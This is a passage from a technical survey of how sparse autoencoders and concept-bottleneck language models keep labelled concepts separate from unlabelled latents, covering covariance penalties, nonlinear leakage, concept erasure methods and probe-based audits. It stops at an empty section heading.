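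The reconstruction error limits this. Suppose 90% of reptiles have scales but only 5% of other animals do. To have equal means on the two groups, a free latent for scales would need to be 18 times as strong on scaly non-reptiles as on scaly reptiles, and the reconstruction would then contain far too much "scales" for the non-reptiles. A latent could reach equal means more easily if it responded to two properties, one common and weak among A inputs and one rare and strong among B inputs. Superposition makes such mixed latents possible, but whether the penalty produces them in trained SAEs is an empirical question.

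This balance also depends on the data. If the latent in the table is active on 20% of B inputs in a new dataset instead of 10%, its mean under B doubles to 1, and its covariance with the label for A changes from 0 to −0.125. The birth-city example is even more sensitive to the data. If birth-city questions fall from half of the data to a fifth, and nothing else changes, the covariance between the slot and the free latent rises from 0 to 0.24. A latent that was independent of the concept would not be affected by a change in how common the concept is.

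Even without such a shift, training can fit covariances to a particular sample. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, tested this on short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They took each biography's representation from the language model BERT and removed gender with RLACE, a method that trains a linear projection against a linear classifier. Linear classifiers of gender were then at most 2% more accurate than always guessing the majority. Next, they trained a binary classifier specifically to reveal gender through its output. On held-out biographies, the output revealed some information about gender, though less than the original representations contained. They attribute the remaining information to imperfect generalization by RLACE. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way to predict profession revealed much less about gender.

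### Latents that are informative only together

A free latent can also be completely independent of a concept and still help to reveal it. Take two independent free latents, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose that the concept is present exactly when they differ. This is the exclusive-or of the two latents:

| First latent | Second latent | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | absent |
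| 0 | 1 | present |
| 1 | 0 | present |
| 1 | 1 | absent |

The concept is present half the time whatever the value of the first latent, and the same is true of the second. Each latent alone therefore carries no information about the concept, but the two together determine it. Replacing the covariances with the mutual information between each free latent and the slot would not help, because every such term would still be zero. A penalty on the covariance between the two free latents would not help either, because they are independent of each other.

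Very little nonlinearity is enough to recover the concept. If the latents are f₁ and f₂, the expression

f₁ + f₂ − 2 ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1)

is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. A network with one hidden unit and a direct connection from its inputs can compute it.

The exact version of this example is less plausible for an SAE, because its latents are usually off. If each latent were independently active on 10% of inputs, their exclusive-or would be correlated with both of them, and the penalty would detect it. But sparse latents can still carry this kind of information through whether they are active on the same inputs. Suppose that under A both latents are active together on 10% of inputs, and under B each is active on 10% of inputs but never together. Each latent then has the same distribution under both concepts, yet whenever at least one is active, the pair identifies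 the concept. Because both latents are usually off, the best guess is right only 60% of the time when the concepts are equally common, and the pair carries 0.15 bits about the concept. An SAE has thousands of free latents, so many such small contributions could add up.

Ravfogel and colleagues studied a continuous version of the exclusive-or pattern. They call a representation log-linearly guarded if no log-linear model (one that passes linear scores through a softmax) reduces the cross-entropy of predicting the concept by more than a small amount ε. They then asked whether a classifier trained for another task on guarded representations could reveal the concept through its predictions.

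When a representation has zero covariance with a concept, a classifier trained on that representation can still reveal the concept through its predictions if it has more than two possible outputs. "Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications" proves that a classifier with two outputs can't do this, but only for a binary concept and a simplified family of models whose output probabilities take only two values. The paper also gives an example where a classifier with more outputs can. The data form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, and diagonally opposite clusters share the same concept value. A softmax classifier with four classes can use the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), multiplied by a large constant. It then predicts the quadrant, which determines the concept. More generally, if linear boundaries divide the data into K regions that each contain only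 one concept value, some classifier with K classes reveals the concept almost completely.

Their experiment with the biographies is consistent with this. After RLACE, they trained classifiers with 2 to 64 outputs to reveal gender, and 4 to 8 outputs were enough to recover it almost perfectly. Because they trained these classifiers specifically to reveal gender, the result shows that the information was still there, but not that an ordinary classifier would use it. Similarly, when an SAE's penalty is zero, a linear probe on its free latents might find nothing while an only slightly more complex classifier recovers the concept.

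Belrose and colleagues suggest that erasing concepts from deep networks may not require fundamentally nonlinear methods, because research has had some success in describing networks as encoding features in linear subspaces. This is a reasonable argument for taking linear guardedness seriously, but a feature that a model encodes linearly can still leave nonlinear traces after linear erasure, as gender in the biographies illustrates. Belrose and colleagues applied their eraser at every layer of a language model, not just one, in a procedure they call concept scrubbing.

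### What it costs to remove nonlinear information

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) discusses a linear measure of dependence equal to the sum of squared cross-covariances, the same quantity as the AlignSAE penalty. Because this measure misses nonlinear dependence, the paper's method minimizes a stronger one, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC uses covariances between nonlinear functions of the two variables, and for suitable families of functions it is zero only if the variables are independent.

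The choice of functions determines which dependencies are detected. Including the square of each latent would detect the latent whose differences in frequency and strength cancel out in the mean, because its mean square is 0.5 under A and 2.5 under B. It would miss the exclusive-or example, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. Detecting that dependence requires a function of both latents together. Akbari and colleagues similarly criticize some earlier nonlinear erasers, which map the representation into a richer space and erase the concept linearly there. This protects only against linear classifiers in that space.

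They also report that a suitable classifier could still partly recover protected attributes after erasure by other nonlinear methods, including ones that fine-tune the language model. In plots of the erased biographies, men and women within the same profession remained distinguishable. Their own method, Obliviator, removes dependence in small steps and tracks how much useful information is lost. At each level of erasure, it preserved more performance on the intended task than the comparison methods. The losses were smaller for more capable language models, whose representations already separated the protected attribute from other content better.

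Erasing nonlinear information can damage a representation much more than linear erasure does. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE rescales the representation to have equal variance in all directions, then removes at most one direction. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that makes the whole distribution of the representation similar across groups. Removing a few dimensions greatly reduced how well a classifier could recover the concept, but strong erasure often required removing many. Beyond a certain point, removing more dimensions improved erasure only slightly and made the representation considerably less useful for other purposes.

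In the same comparison, the earlier method FaRM erased gender well but lost a lot of useful information. Akbari and colleagues found that attributes could still be partly recovered after FaRM. The findings may differ because of the data or the test classifiers, but they are a reason for caution when a nonlinear probe fails to recover an attribute. Unlike the LEACE theorem, a failed probe leaves open the possibility that another classifier might succeed.

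In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) study an autoencoder with a structure similar to a divided SAE. An encoder turns the activation x into a code z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the concept label c. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus an HSIC penalty on the dependence between z and c. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of c, then z contains everything in x apart from the concept. This is because x and z determine each other once c is fixed.

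The proof assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the concept. If it isn't, part of that content also reveals the concept, and no code can preserve all the content while hiding the concept completely. In a simulation, small departures from this assumption caused only small losses in erasure and steering. Simai and colleagues also report a better trade-off between erasure and usefulness than earlier methods, including Obliviator. They note that the guarantee applies to representations that meet the conditions, and that training may not produce such representations.

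*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) treats the trade-off more generally. It defines erasure as perfect when the mutual information between the erased representation and the concept is zero. It gives conditions under which perfect erasure is possible and an upper bound on how much information about the original representation the erased one can keep. It also considers relaxed erasure, which lets a little information about the concept remain.

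For a divided SAE, the trade-off depends on how closely the unlabelled properties are related to the labelled concepts. Suppose half of all animal images show reptiles, and scales occur on 90% of reptiles and 5% of other animals, as before. A binary free latent that is independent of "reptile" has to be on equally often for both groups, so it would give the wrong value for scales on at least 42% of images. The reptile slot could make up for part of this by adding an average amount of "scales" to every reptile, but its decoder direction is fixed. The decoder of Simai and colleagues is more flexible because it can map the same code z to different outputs depending on the label. An SAE that required complete independence would therefore probably lose more reconstruction quality than their autoencoder does.

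## Other ways to keep the two groups apart

AlignSAE's cross-covariance penalty is one of several methods that discourage a model from representing a labelled concept in both the labelled and unlabelled parts of its code. Most of the others come from models trained with built-in concepts rather than from SAEs. They differ in the kinds of dependence between the parts that they can detect. Researchers have mostly evaluated them by measuring accuracy, steering or the value of the penalty itself, and have much less often tested what the unlabelled part still contains.

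### Decorrelation, whitening and mutual information

Concept-residual image models had this problem before SAEs did. Their task accuracy (how often the final classifier is right) and concept accuracy (how often the model predicts the concepts correctly) can both be perfect even if the residual contains a copy of every concept, so training for accuracy does not penalize the copying. Zabounidis and colleagues compared three ways to separate the two parts: decorrelation, whitening and minimizing mutual information.

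Decorrelation penalizes linear dependence between the concepts and the residual, so it misses the same kinds of dependence as the AlignSAE penalty. Whitening instead multiplies the combined vector of concepts and residual by a matrix that gives every coordinate a variance of 1 and every pair of coordinates a covariance of zero. The covariances are exactly zero on the data used to compute the matrix, whereas a penalty usually only makes them small.

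The transformation can also change the concepts. Suppose a concept unit s and a residual unit r each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Symmetric whitening replaces s with 1.19s − 0.40r. The new unit has a correlation of 0.95 with the old one, but its value depends partly on the residual. Replacing r with (r − 0.6s)/0.8 would remove the correlation without changing s. Full whitening also removes correlations among the concepts, even when they are related in meaning, as "black" and "dark in colour" are.

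Mutual information is zero only if the concepts and the residual are independent, so minimizing it also addresses nonlinear dependence, including the exclusive-or example. But it has to be estimated from samples, often with an auxiliary network, and training will not remove a dependence that the estimate misses. When the estimate is good, training also removes related content that the task may need, such as scales on reptiles.

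*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design, the Concept Bottleneck Generative Model, with a penalty that pushes the vectors for the known and unknown parts to be orthogonal. However, two vectors can be orthogonal on every input and still carry the same information. If the known part is (*a*, 0) and the unknown part is (0, *a*), their inner product is always zero, but *a* can be read exactly from either one. A covariance penalty would detect this shared information.

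### Steerling-8B: concepts built into a language model

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models. Their Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens. All the figures for it here are the company's own. Just before the output layer, the model splits its activation h, a vector of 4,096 numbers, into three parts:

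h = k + u + e

Here k is the contribution of 33,732 labelled concepts, u is the contribution of 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels, and e is the residual. Each concept contributes its activation multiplied by a learned vector, which is analogous to a decoder direction. An automatic annotator labels each passage with the concepts that occur in it.

An SAE describes an already trained model. Guide Labs instead trained the concepts together with the language model, so the model computes its output from them. The method therefore can't simply be applied to an existing model, and its results may not carry over to an SAE fitted to frozen activations.

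The loss that keeps u apart from k is

L_indep = ‖UᵀK‖² / (d²(m − 1))

The rows of K and U are the vectors k and u for the m masked tokens in a batch, after subtracting their means. Each vector has d = 4,096 coordinates. Apart from a scaling factor, the penalty is the sum of squared covariances between every coordinate of k and every coordinate of u, about 16.8 million pairs. During pretraining, the penalty updates only the part of the network that computes u.

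AlignSAE compares individual latents, whereas this loss compares sums of many concepts' contributions, so dependences between individual concepts can cancel out. For example, suppose three labelled concepts have vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, so they add up to zero. If an unlabelled concept is equally correlated with all three, its covariance with k is zero.

Madsen and colleagues justify the linear measure by pointing out that the output layer is linear. If all the covariances are zero, the contributions of k and u to any token's score are uncorrelated. They also conclude that the two parts do not encode overlapping information, but this does not follow. The scores pass through a softmax over 100,281 possible tokens, so Ravfogel and colleagues' result for classifiers with more than two outputs applies here.

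The loss value is also hard to interpret. Halving u divides the loss by four without changing any correlation. Even if k and u were independent, sampling noise would keep the expected loss at roughly the average variance of k's coordinates times the average variance of u's coordinates.

Steerling's training also guards against leakage into slots. During pretraining, Guide Labs computed the output using the true labels of labelled concepts instead of their predicted activations, at first always and later half the time. Because a label is fixed, training can't make it carry extra information to lower the language-modelling loss. In a smaller model, phasing out the replacement entirely lowered the match between concept vectors and concept names from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. But no labels are available when the model generates text, so Guide Labs phased out the replacement during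 a second, shorter training stage called mid-training, which ended the protection.

### What the residual can carry

Because the three parts add up to h, anything removed from u moves into e unless k or h changes. If k and u each hold half of a concept, the independence loss can reduce u's half to zero, but that half then moves into e. The output layer receives the same h, so setting the labelled concept to zero still removes only half of it.

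The residual also has a lot of capacity. To save memory, Guide Labs built the vectors of all 101,196 unlabelled concepts from 256 shared vectors, so u can vary in only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions. The labelled concepts and the residual must supply the rest. In a smaller model, building the vectors this way lowered the share of the prediction attributed to concepts from about 0.90 to 0.80.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version with no residual. Madsen and colleagues later compared both versions in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark where guessing gives 0.25, was about 0.31 without the residual and 0.36 with it. They kept the residual and used dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training, to reduce the model's reliance on it.

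During mid-training, they also split the independence loss into two equally weighted terms, one for u and k and one for e and k. If both were zero, a linear regression of h on k would return k plus a constant, so the labelled concepts would account for everything in h that is linearly related to k. This keeps information linearly related to k out of the residual, but only to the extent that the terms reach zero, and nonlinear dependence could remain.

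After mid-training, labelled and unlabelled concepts together accounted for about 88% of the output scores by absolute size, and the residual for the other 12%. These shares don't show what information the residual contains, and it could encode a yes-or-no concept using very little capacity. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model's release, reports that deleting the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the model relies mostly on its concepts, but those benchmarks may not depend on the information that the residual duplicates.

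### How well Steerling separates the parts

The independence loss stayed low for about two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply to a peak near 2.7 and ended at 1.91. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to heavier masking and to the model's growing reliance on its own concept predictions, because both coincided with it. After mid-training the loss was 19% lower, at 1.55, and they credit the two-term version for the drop.

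The evidence for that explanation is weak. Mid-training also changed the data, the masking, the learning rate and the number of concepts that could be active at once. In smaller models, similar changes at the end of training reduced the loss three- to tenfold, and Madsen and colleagues describe no second term for those runs. None of their seven design ablations removed the independence loss, so its own effect on separation and capability is unknown.

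They also report that the loss falls as models grow. From the trend with training compute, they predicted a loss of 2.16 for Steerling, and the actual loss was lower, at 1.55. But a second fit, which used model size and data separately and described the small models more accurately, predicted 0.62, so the actual loss was about two and a half times as high as that fit predicted. The division by d² may also contribute to the downward trend. If the covariances involve the same number of directions and keep their size, a model four times as wide has a loss one sixteenth as large.

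Madsen and colleagues report that labelled and unlabelled concepts overlap more after instruction tuning, but they also say the independence loss decreased, which would mean less overlap. They offer no firm explanation for the change.

The company's other evidence is less direct. Ismail and colleagues report that classifiers detect concepts better from the concept representations than from the residual ones. This could be true even if a lot of concept information leaked into the residual representations, for example if the AUROCs were 0.95 and 0.93. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) plots the concept vectors on a two-dimensional map, where labelled and unlabelled concepts occupy distinct but adjacent regions. This pattern could arise simply because the unlabelled vectors are built from 256 shared ones. The map also compares the vectors' directions,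 and concepts with different directions can still be active on the same inputs.

Suppressing a concept successfully would not show that the labelled part held the only copy of it either. Guide Labs subtract the concept's vector from the model's activations and also lower the scores of tokens that the vector promotes. The second step lowers those scores whether they came from k, u or e, so suppression can work even if there is another copy elsewhere.

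### Training against a classifier

Adversarial training replaces a fixed measure of dependence between the two groups with a classifier that learns to detect it. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach for text generation. Its model, CB-LLM, has a layer of labelled concept units and a layer of unsupervised units for the other information needed to predict the next word. An adversarial module trains the unsupervised layer to remove information about the concepts.

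These methods usually alternate between two steps. First, the classifier learns to predict the concept from the unsupervised units. Then training adjusts those units to make the classifier's predictions worse, while the model continues to train on its main task.

The second step has to make the classifier uncertain rather than confidently wrong. Suppose concepts A and B are equally common, and an unsupervised unit is 1 under A and 0 under B. If the classifier gives the correct concept a probability of 90%, its cross-entropy loss is 0.11. Maximizing this loss would favour switching the unit to 0 under A and 1 under B, which would raise the loss to 2.30. But the unit would still determine the concept, and the classifier could recover by reversing its rule. A better target is a classifier that gives each concept a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69.

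The choice of classifier determines what adversarial training can detect. By the LEACE theorem, a linear classifier trained to its lowest possible cross-entropy detects the same dependence as the covariances between the unsupervised units and the labels. This is still an advantage over AlignSAE's penalty, which uses the slots' activations in place of the labels. A nonlinear classifier can also detect nonlinear dependence such as the exclusive-or. But the units are trained against only one classifier, and another may still recover the concept. Training is also more complicated, because a classifier that learns too slowly gives the units little useful feedback.

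Sun and colleagues report that their generation model performs as well as a standard one and lets users steer its text. These results are evidence that the steering works, but they do not measure how much information a newly trained classifier could recover from the unsupervised units.

Their text classifiers have no unsupervised units. The final layer receives only the activations of concept units, which number between 208 and 476 depending on the dataset. This rules out leakage into free latents, but the concept units must carry all the information the task requires.

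The way Sun and colleagues make the labels probably adds to leakage into slots. They score each concept by the similarity between its embedding and that of the text. Because ChatGPT suggested the concepts separately for each class, they then set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belongs to another class. For example, if "delicious food" came from the list for positive reviews, its target would be zero for a negative review that praises the food. On Yelp reviews, this correction raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary fine-tuned model. Sun and colleagues describe it as fixing inaccurate scores, and it may do that, but it also trains the concept units to carry information about the class that their names do not mention.

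### Controlling which parameters learn from an example

A different approach restricts where a network learns, without measuring dependence. *Gradient Routing* (2024) assigns each training example a set of weights that multiply the gradients in different parts of the network. In most of its applications the weights are 0 or 1, so they either block the gradient or let it through. Blocking a gradient leaves the activations unchanged, so the whole network still processes the example, but only the chosen parts learn from it.

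Steerling and the Concept Bottleneck SAE already use a simpler form of this, in which some losses update only one part of the network. The restriction depends on the loss and is the same for every example. A divided SAE could route by label instead, so that images labelled "reptile" update the reptile slot but not the free latents.

Routing would remove one cause of duplication, because the free latents would never be trained to reconstruct labelled reptile images. They could still carry information about the concept, though. A free latent that had learned to respond to scales on fish would probably respond to scales on reptiles too, and routing has no loss term that would detect or correct this. Unlabelled reptile images would also still train the free latents.

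Routing could also increase leakage into slots. If a property occurs only in reptile images, the reptile slot is the only latent that can learn it, even if the property isn't part of the labelled concept. Routing also needs enough examples without labelled concepts. Every question in AlignSAE's biographical data has a labelled relation, so strict routing would stop the free latents from learning anything once supervision began.

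### Losses that separate concepts or latents from one another

Two recent methods reshape the SAE's whole dictionary to separate concepts or latents from one another. Neither divides the dictionary into slots and free latents.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, want to stop an image generator from producing a chosen concept without damaging related ones. With an earlier SAE method, removing "dogs in cartoon style" also degraded flowers in cartoon style. Their method, SAEParate, adds a contrastive loss. For each image activation, it averages the latents over the image, giving more weight to regions relevant to the concept, and scales the resulting vector to length 1. For two such vectors v_i and v_j with the same concept, the loss is

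−log [exp(v_i · v_j / τ) / Σ exp(v_i · v_k / τ)]

where the sum runs over all other examples k in the batch and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the batch contains one other example of the concept, with a similarity of 0.9, and one example of a different concept. If the similarity to the different concept is 0.5, the loss is 0.37. If it is zero, the loss is 0.15. Since the latents can't be negative, a similarity of zero means that the two examples have no active latents in common.

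The loss can therefore detect overlap anywhere in the code, but it does not assign a concept to any particular latent. Kim and colleagues prefer this to SAEmnesia, which designates one latent per concept, because they think a single latent may be too restrictive for fine-grained concepts. A possible drawback is that the basic loss treats cartoon dogs and cartoon flowers as entirely different. This discourages a shared "cartoon style" latent, which would be useful for other purposes.

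Kim and colleagues report better removal than earlier methods on a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, particularly for combinations of a style and an object. They also report that the latents form clearer clusters by concept. This could be a disadvantage for a divided SAE, because applying the loss to the whole code would train the free latents to carry information about the labelled concepts.

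Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, works on decoder directions and uses no concept labels. A second, smaller SAE learns to reconstruct the decoder directions of the first from a limited set of shared directions. The first SAE then incurs a penalty for each direction w that the second reconstructs well:

p = exp(−‖w − ŵ‖² / σ²)

where ŵ is the reconstruction and σ² is a constant. With σ² = 1, a perfectly reconstructed direction has a penalty of 1, and one with a squared error of 1 has a penalty of 0.37. The two SAEs train in turns. This is intended to stop one latent from blending several meanings. In an example from GPT-2 large, the ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the new SAE had one for "excessively" and another for "also".

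This penalty depends only on the decoder. It might discourage a free latent from having the same direction as a slot, but it would not penalize latents that have unrelated directions and are active on the same inputs. Levinson measured this co-activation by correlating the on-off patterns of each pair of latents. The average absolute correlation fell by 7.5%, from 0.00227 to about 0.00210. But four other ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.00215 and varied very little. If they are comparable, the reduction relative to them was only about 2%.

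The score on an automated test of how well descriptions of latents predict their behaviour rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale from −1 to 1. The new SAE scored higher on 51.6% of matched pairs of latents, so the typical gain was small. Its reconstruction error was 9.3% higher. A control without the penalty showed no systematic effect, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes. A stronger penalty raised co-activation instead of lowering it. The results on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, came from SAEs that had not finished training, and Levinson treats them as preliminary.

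| Method | What it keeps apart | What it can miss | Main cost or risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decorrelation | Concepts and residual | Nonlinear dependence | Can remove useful correlated content | Zabounidis and colleagues compared it on image models |
| Whitening | All coordinates | Nonlinear dependence | Can mix residual content into concept units | Same comparison |
| Minimizing mutual information | Concepts and residual | Whatever the estimate misses | Needs an estimator; can remove useful related content | Same comparison |
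| Steerling's independence loss | Labelled concepts and unlabelled ones; later also the residual | Nonlinear dependence and cancelling covariances | Own cost unknown | Loss of 1.55 after mid-training; no ablation of the loss |
| Adversarial training | Concept labels and unsupervised units | Whatever the classifier can't learn | A second network to train | Sun and colleagues report performance and steering |
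| Gradient routing, if applied to a divided SAE | The parameters that learn from labelled examples | All dependence, since it measures none | Free latents learn from less data; leakage into slots | No result for a divided SAE |
| SAEParate | Activation patterns of different concepts | Which latents carry a concept | May discourage shared latents | Better concept removal, according to Kim and colleagues |
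| MetaSAEs | Decoder directions | Co-activation of latents with unrelated directions | 9.3% higher reconstruction error | Co-activation down 7.5%, or about 2% against other baselines |

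## How to test for information shared between the two groups

The free latents can still contain information about a labelled concept when the penalty is small, because some forms of dependence do not affect the penalty. An audit of a divided SAE therefore needs other tests. The simplest recomputes the covariances on new data, and the most demanding combines the slots from one input with the free latents from another. The more demanding tests give more evidence about what the model uses, but they can also fail for reasons unrelated to leakage.

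### Covariance on new data

An auditor can start with inputs that the SAE did not train on. Concept labels are a better choice than the slots' activations, since the guarantee about linear predictors applies to labels. The auditor should also convert each covariance to a correlation, because otherwise shrinking the free latents would lower the result without removing any information.

Even independent latents have nonzero correlations in a finite sample. To estimate their size, the auditor shuffles the labels among the inputs many times and repeats the calculation. With N inputs, the squared correlation between a latent and the shuffled labels averages 1/(N − 1). For 1,000 inputs and AlignSAE's 10,000 free latents, the squared correlations with one label add up to about 10 by chance, so a total of 10 with the real labels would be no evidence of leakage. One latent can add at most 1 to this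 total, so the largest single correlation needs its own comparison with the shuffled data.

A result well above the shuffled range means the free latents carry linear information about the concept, although that information may come from a related property, such as having scales when the concept is reptiles. A result within the range does not rule out nonlinear dependence.

### Probes on the free latents

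The next test is to train a probe to predict the concept from the free latents alone, then score it on new inputs. A linear probe comes first, then a nonlinear one, such as a small neural network, which can also use interactions between latents.

The probe's loss gives a lower bound on the information in the free latents. For two equally common concepts, always predicting 50% gives a cross-entropy of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. If a probe reaches 0.45, the latents carry at least 0.693 − 0.45 = 0.243 nats (0.35 bits) of information about the concept, because no predictor can have an expected loss below the uncertainty that remains once the latents are known. Apart from sampling noise, this bound holds for any kind of probe.

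A failed probe does not set an upper limit on how much information the two groups share. The probe may be too simple, or it may have had too few examples to find a weak pattern among 10,000 latents. An auditor can check this by planting a leak of known size in the free latents and seeing whether the same probe finds it. Synthetic data allow a more thorough check. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from known features that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. An auditor could train a divided SAE on such data, with a few features labelled, and compare the probe's results with the ground truth. The synthetic features are linear by construction, so a probe that works on them might still miss nonlinear leaks in a real model.

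The probe's score on the free latents should also be compared with other probe scores. A probe on the raw activation indicates how much information there was to find, and a probe on the slots indicates how much of it they hold. A probe on an ordinary SAE of the same size is also useful, because encoding alone can make a concept harder to read. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression. If probes score 97% on the raw activation, 91% on an ordinary SAE and 90% on the free latents, separation accounts for at most one of the seven lost percentage points.

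A high score can also come from the wording of the input. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, reports that probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained language model's activations and 84% on those of the same model with random weights. Training an SAE on the random model and testing its free latents would show how much of the concept is readable without anything the model has learned.

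Small differences in probe performance are weak evidence. *SPARC* (2025), which trained single-latent probes on 432 image-labelling tasks, cautions that differences in probe loss may not reflect how well latents align with concepts. Chanin found that the most reliable of the SAE metrics he tested was a probing benchmark with 113 datasets that uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to regularize the probe. Even on that benchmark, with probes on five latents, two single runs had to differ by 0.008 in accuracy before the difference was reliable.

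### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

Härle and colleagues combine the results of several simple probes into one number, the Feature Monosemanticity Score. The score is high when one latent predicts a concept well, the other latents individually predict it badly, and adding them to the first latent improves the prediction only a little. The probes are decision trees, which classify an input by comparing one latent at a time with a threshold.

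Let a₀ be the accuracy of the best single latent, and a_p the accuracy of the best one left after removing the top p. Let c_i be the accuracy of a tree that may use up to i latents in succession, with i going up to n, where the tree is almost perfect. Then

local = 2(a₀ − a_p)

global = 1 − [(c₁ − a₀) + … + (c_n − a₀)] / n

score = a₀ × (local + global) / 2

With several concepts, the final score is the average of their scores. For Shakespearean style in the Guided SAE, the score with p = 1 is 0.89 × (0.34 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.57.

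| Concept | SAE | Local, one latent removed | Local, five removed | Global | Score, one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Toxicity | Guided | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Shakespearean style | Guided | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Private information | Ordinary | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
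| Private information | Guided | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

Latents with no information about a concept would score about 0.25. The code that Härle and colleagues provide scores the trees on separate test data, so accuracy with such latents would be about 0.5 throughout, making the local part 0 and the global part 1. The ordinary SAE's average of 0.27 is barely above this baseline, although its latents together predict the concepts well. The Guided SAE's 0.52 is a clear improvement, but it is about a third of the way from 0.25 to 1.

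The separate parts are more useful than the total for detecting leakage. The Guided SAE's global part averages 0.90, so the tree was about 10 percentage points more accurate on average when it could use more latents than when it used only the best one. The other latents therefore contain information about the concept that the slot lacks. With the top five latents removed, the best remaining one is about 66% accurate in both kinds of SAE.

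The local part considers the remaining latents one at a time, so it can miss a concept that many latents each encode weakly. If 101 independent latents each predict a concept with 55% accuracy, the best of them looks almost useless, but a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. A probe on all the remaining latents is therefore needed even when the best one scores low.

### Removing the slots

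A removal test deletes the slots' contribution and looks for the concept in what is left. The activation is a sum,

h = slot part + free part + bias + error

where the error is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Subtracting only the slot part leaves the error in place. Karvonen and colleagues do this in most of their removal tests, because otherwise the change would include the loss of the error as well as the loss of the chosen latents. But the error may itself contain the concept. An auditor should therefore also decode the free latents without it. If a probe finds the concept only when the error is present, the free latents may be clean, but deleting the slot still fails to remove the concept from the model.

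The probe has to be trained after the removal. An old probe may fail only because the direction it relied on is gone, while a new one can find another copy of the information. A new probe on the decoded vector tests what the model would receive, but it can miss information that a probe on the free latents would find, because AlignSAE's decoder turns 10,000 free latents into 768 numbers and may lose some information.

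*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes a method that ties a concept to a reserved dimension, which can then be deleted from the network. A test for shared information is needed because, according to the paper, the concept is expected to have left "a lasting imprint on the representations of the remaining dimensions" that may still be detectable after the deletion.

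The edited activation can also be put back into the language model. If GPT-2 still answers the birth-city question after AlignSAE's slots are neutralized, the relation must come from elsewhere, possibly the free latents, the reconstruction error, or the words of the question, which later layers can still access at earlier positions. Replacing the entire activation with its average helps to distinguish these cases. If the model still answers correctly, its answer does not depend on this activation, and the test cannot reveal leakage in it.

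If the model fails after the slots are set to zero, the cause may be that the edit produced an unnatural activation. AlignSAE's slots may rarely be near zero, since its softmax loss depends only on the differences between them. Setting each slot to its average usually disturbs the activation less. A newly trained probe would perform the same with zeros or averages, because either way the slots add the same vector to every input. Removing an equally large contribution from randomly chosen free latents would show how much damage any edit of that size does.

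Karvonen and colleagues regard removal as a stronger test than steering. Steering a few latents can change the model's behaviour even when many others carry the concept, but removing the concept works only if it includes every latent that carries it.

### Targeted probe perturbation

SAEBench includes a removal test that also checks for side effects. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced it as targeted probe perturbation. The data give each text exactly one label, such as the profession of the person in a biography. The test trains a linear probe for every label, finds the latents that contribute most to each probe, and sets one label's latents to zero at a time. The score is

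(average drop in accuracy of the targeted probe) − (average drop of the other probes)

Suppose that removing the latents for "dentist" lowers the dentist probe from 95% to 60% and the other probes by 2 points on average. The contribution to the score is 0.35 − 0.02 = 0.33. If half of the test examples are dentists, removing the concept completely would give about 0.45. (The formula printed in SAEBench has the opposite sign, but the explanation there and in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) makes clear that a larger drop in the targeted probe should raise the score.)

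This test is simpler with a divided SAE, because the auditor can remove a concept's slot without searching for the relevant latents. If the probe for that concept then performs only slightly worse, that would suggest the concept is also represented elsewhere. If the probes for other concepts perform much worse, that would suggest the slot carries more than its own concept. The test uses probes trained before the removal, so it can miss copies of the concept that those probes did not rely on.

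Chanin recommends against using this benchmark to compare SAEs. With 50 latents removed, repeated runs on one SAE gave an average score of 0.094, and the scores from two single runs had to differ by 0.083 to be distinguishable. On synthetic data, the score with ten latents removed barely correlated with how well the SAE had recovered the true features. With 50 or more removed, the score fell as SAEs trained for longer. Some of this noise may come from the search for relevant latents, which fixed slots make unnecessary. Chanin audited ordinary SAEs, so it is not known whether the test is more reliable with fixed slots.

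### Exchanging slots between inputs

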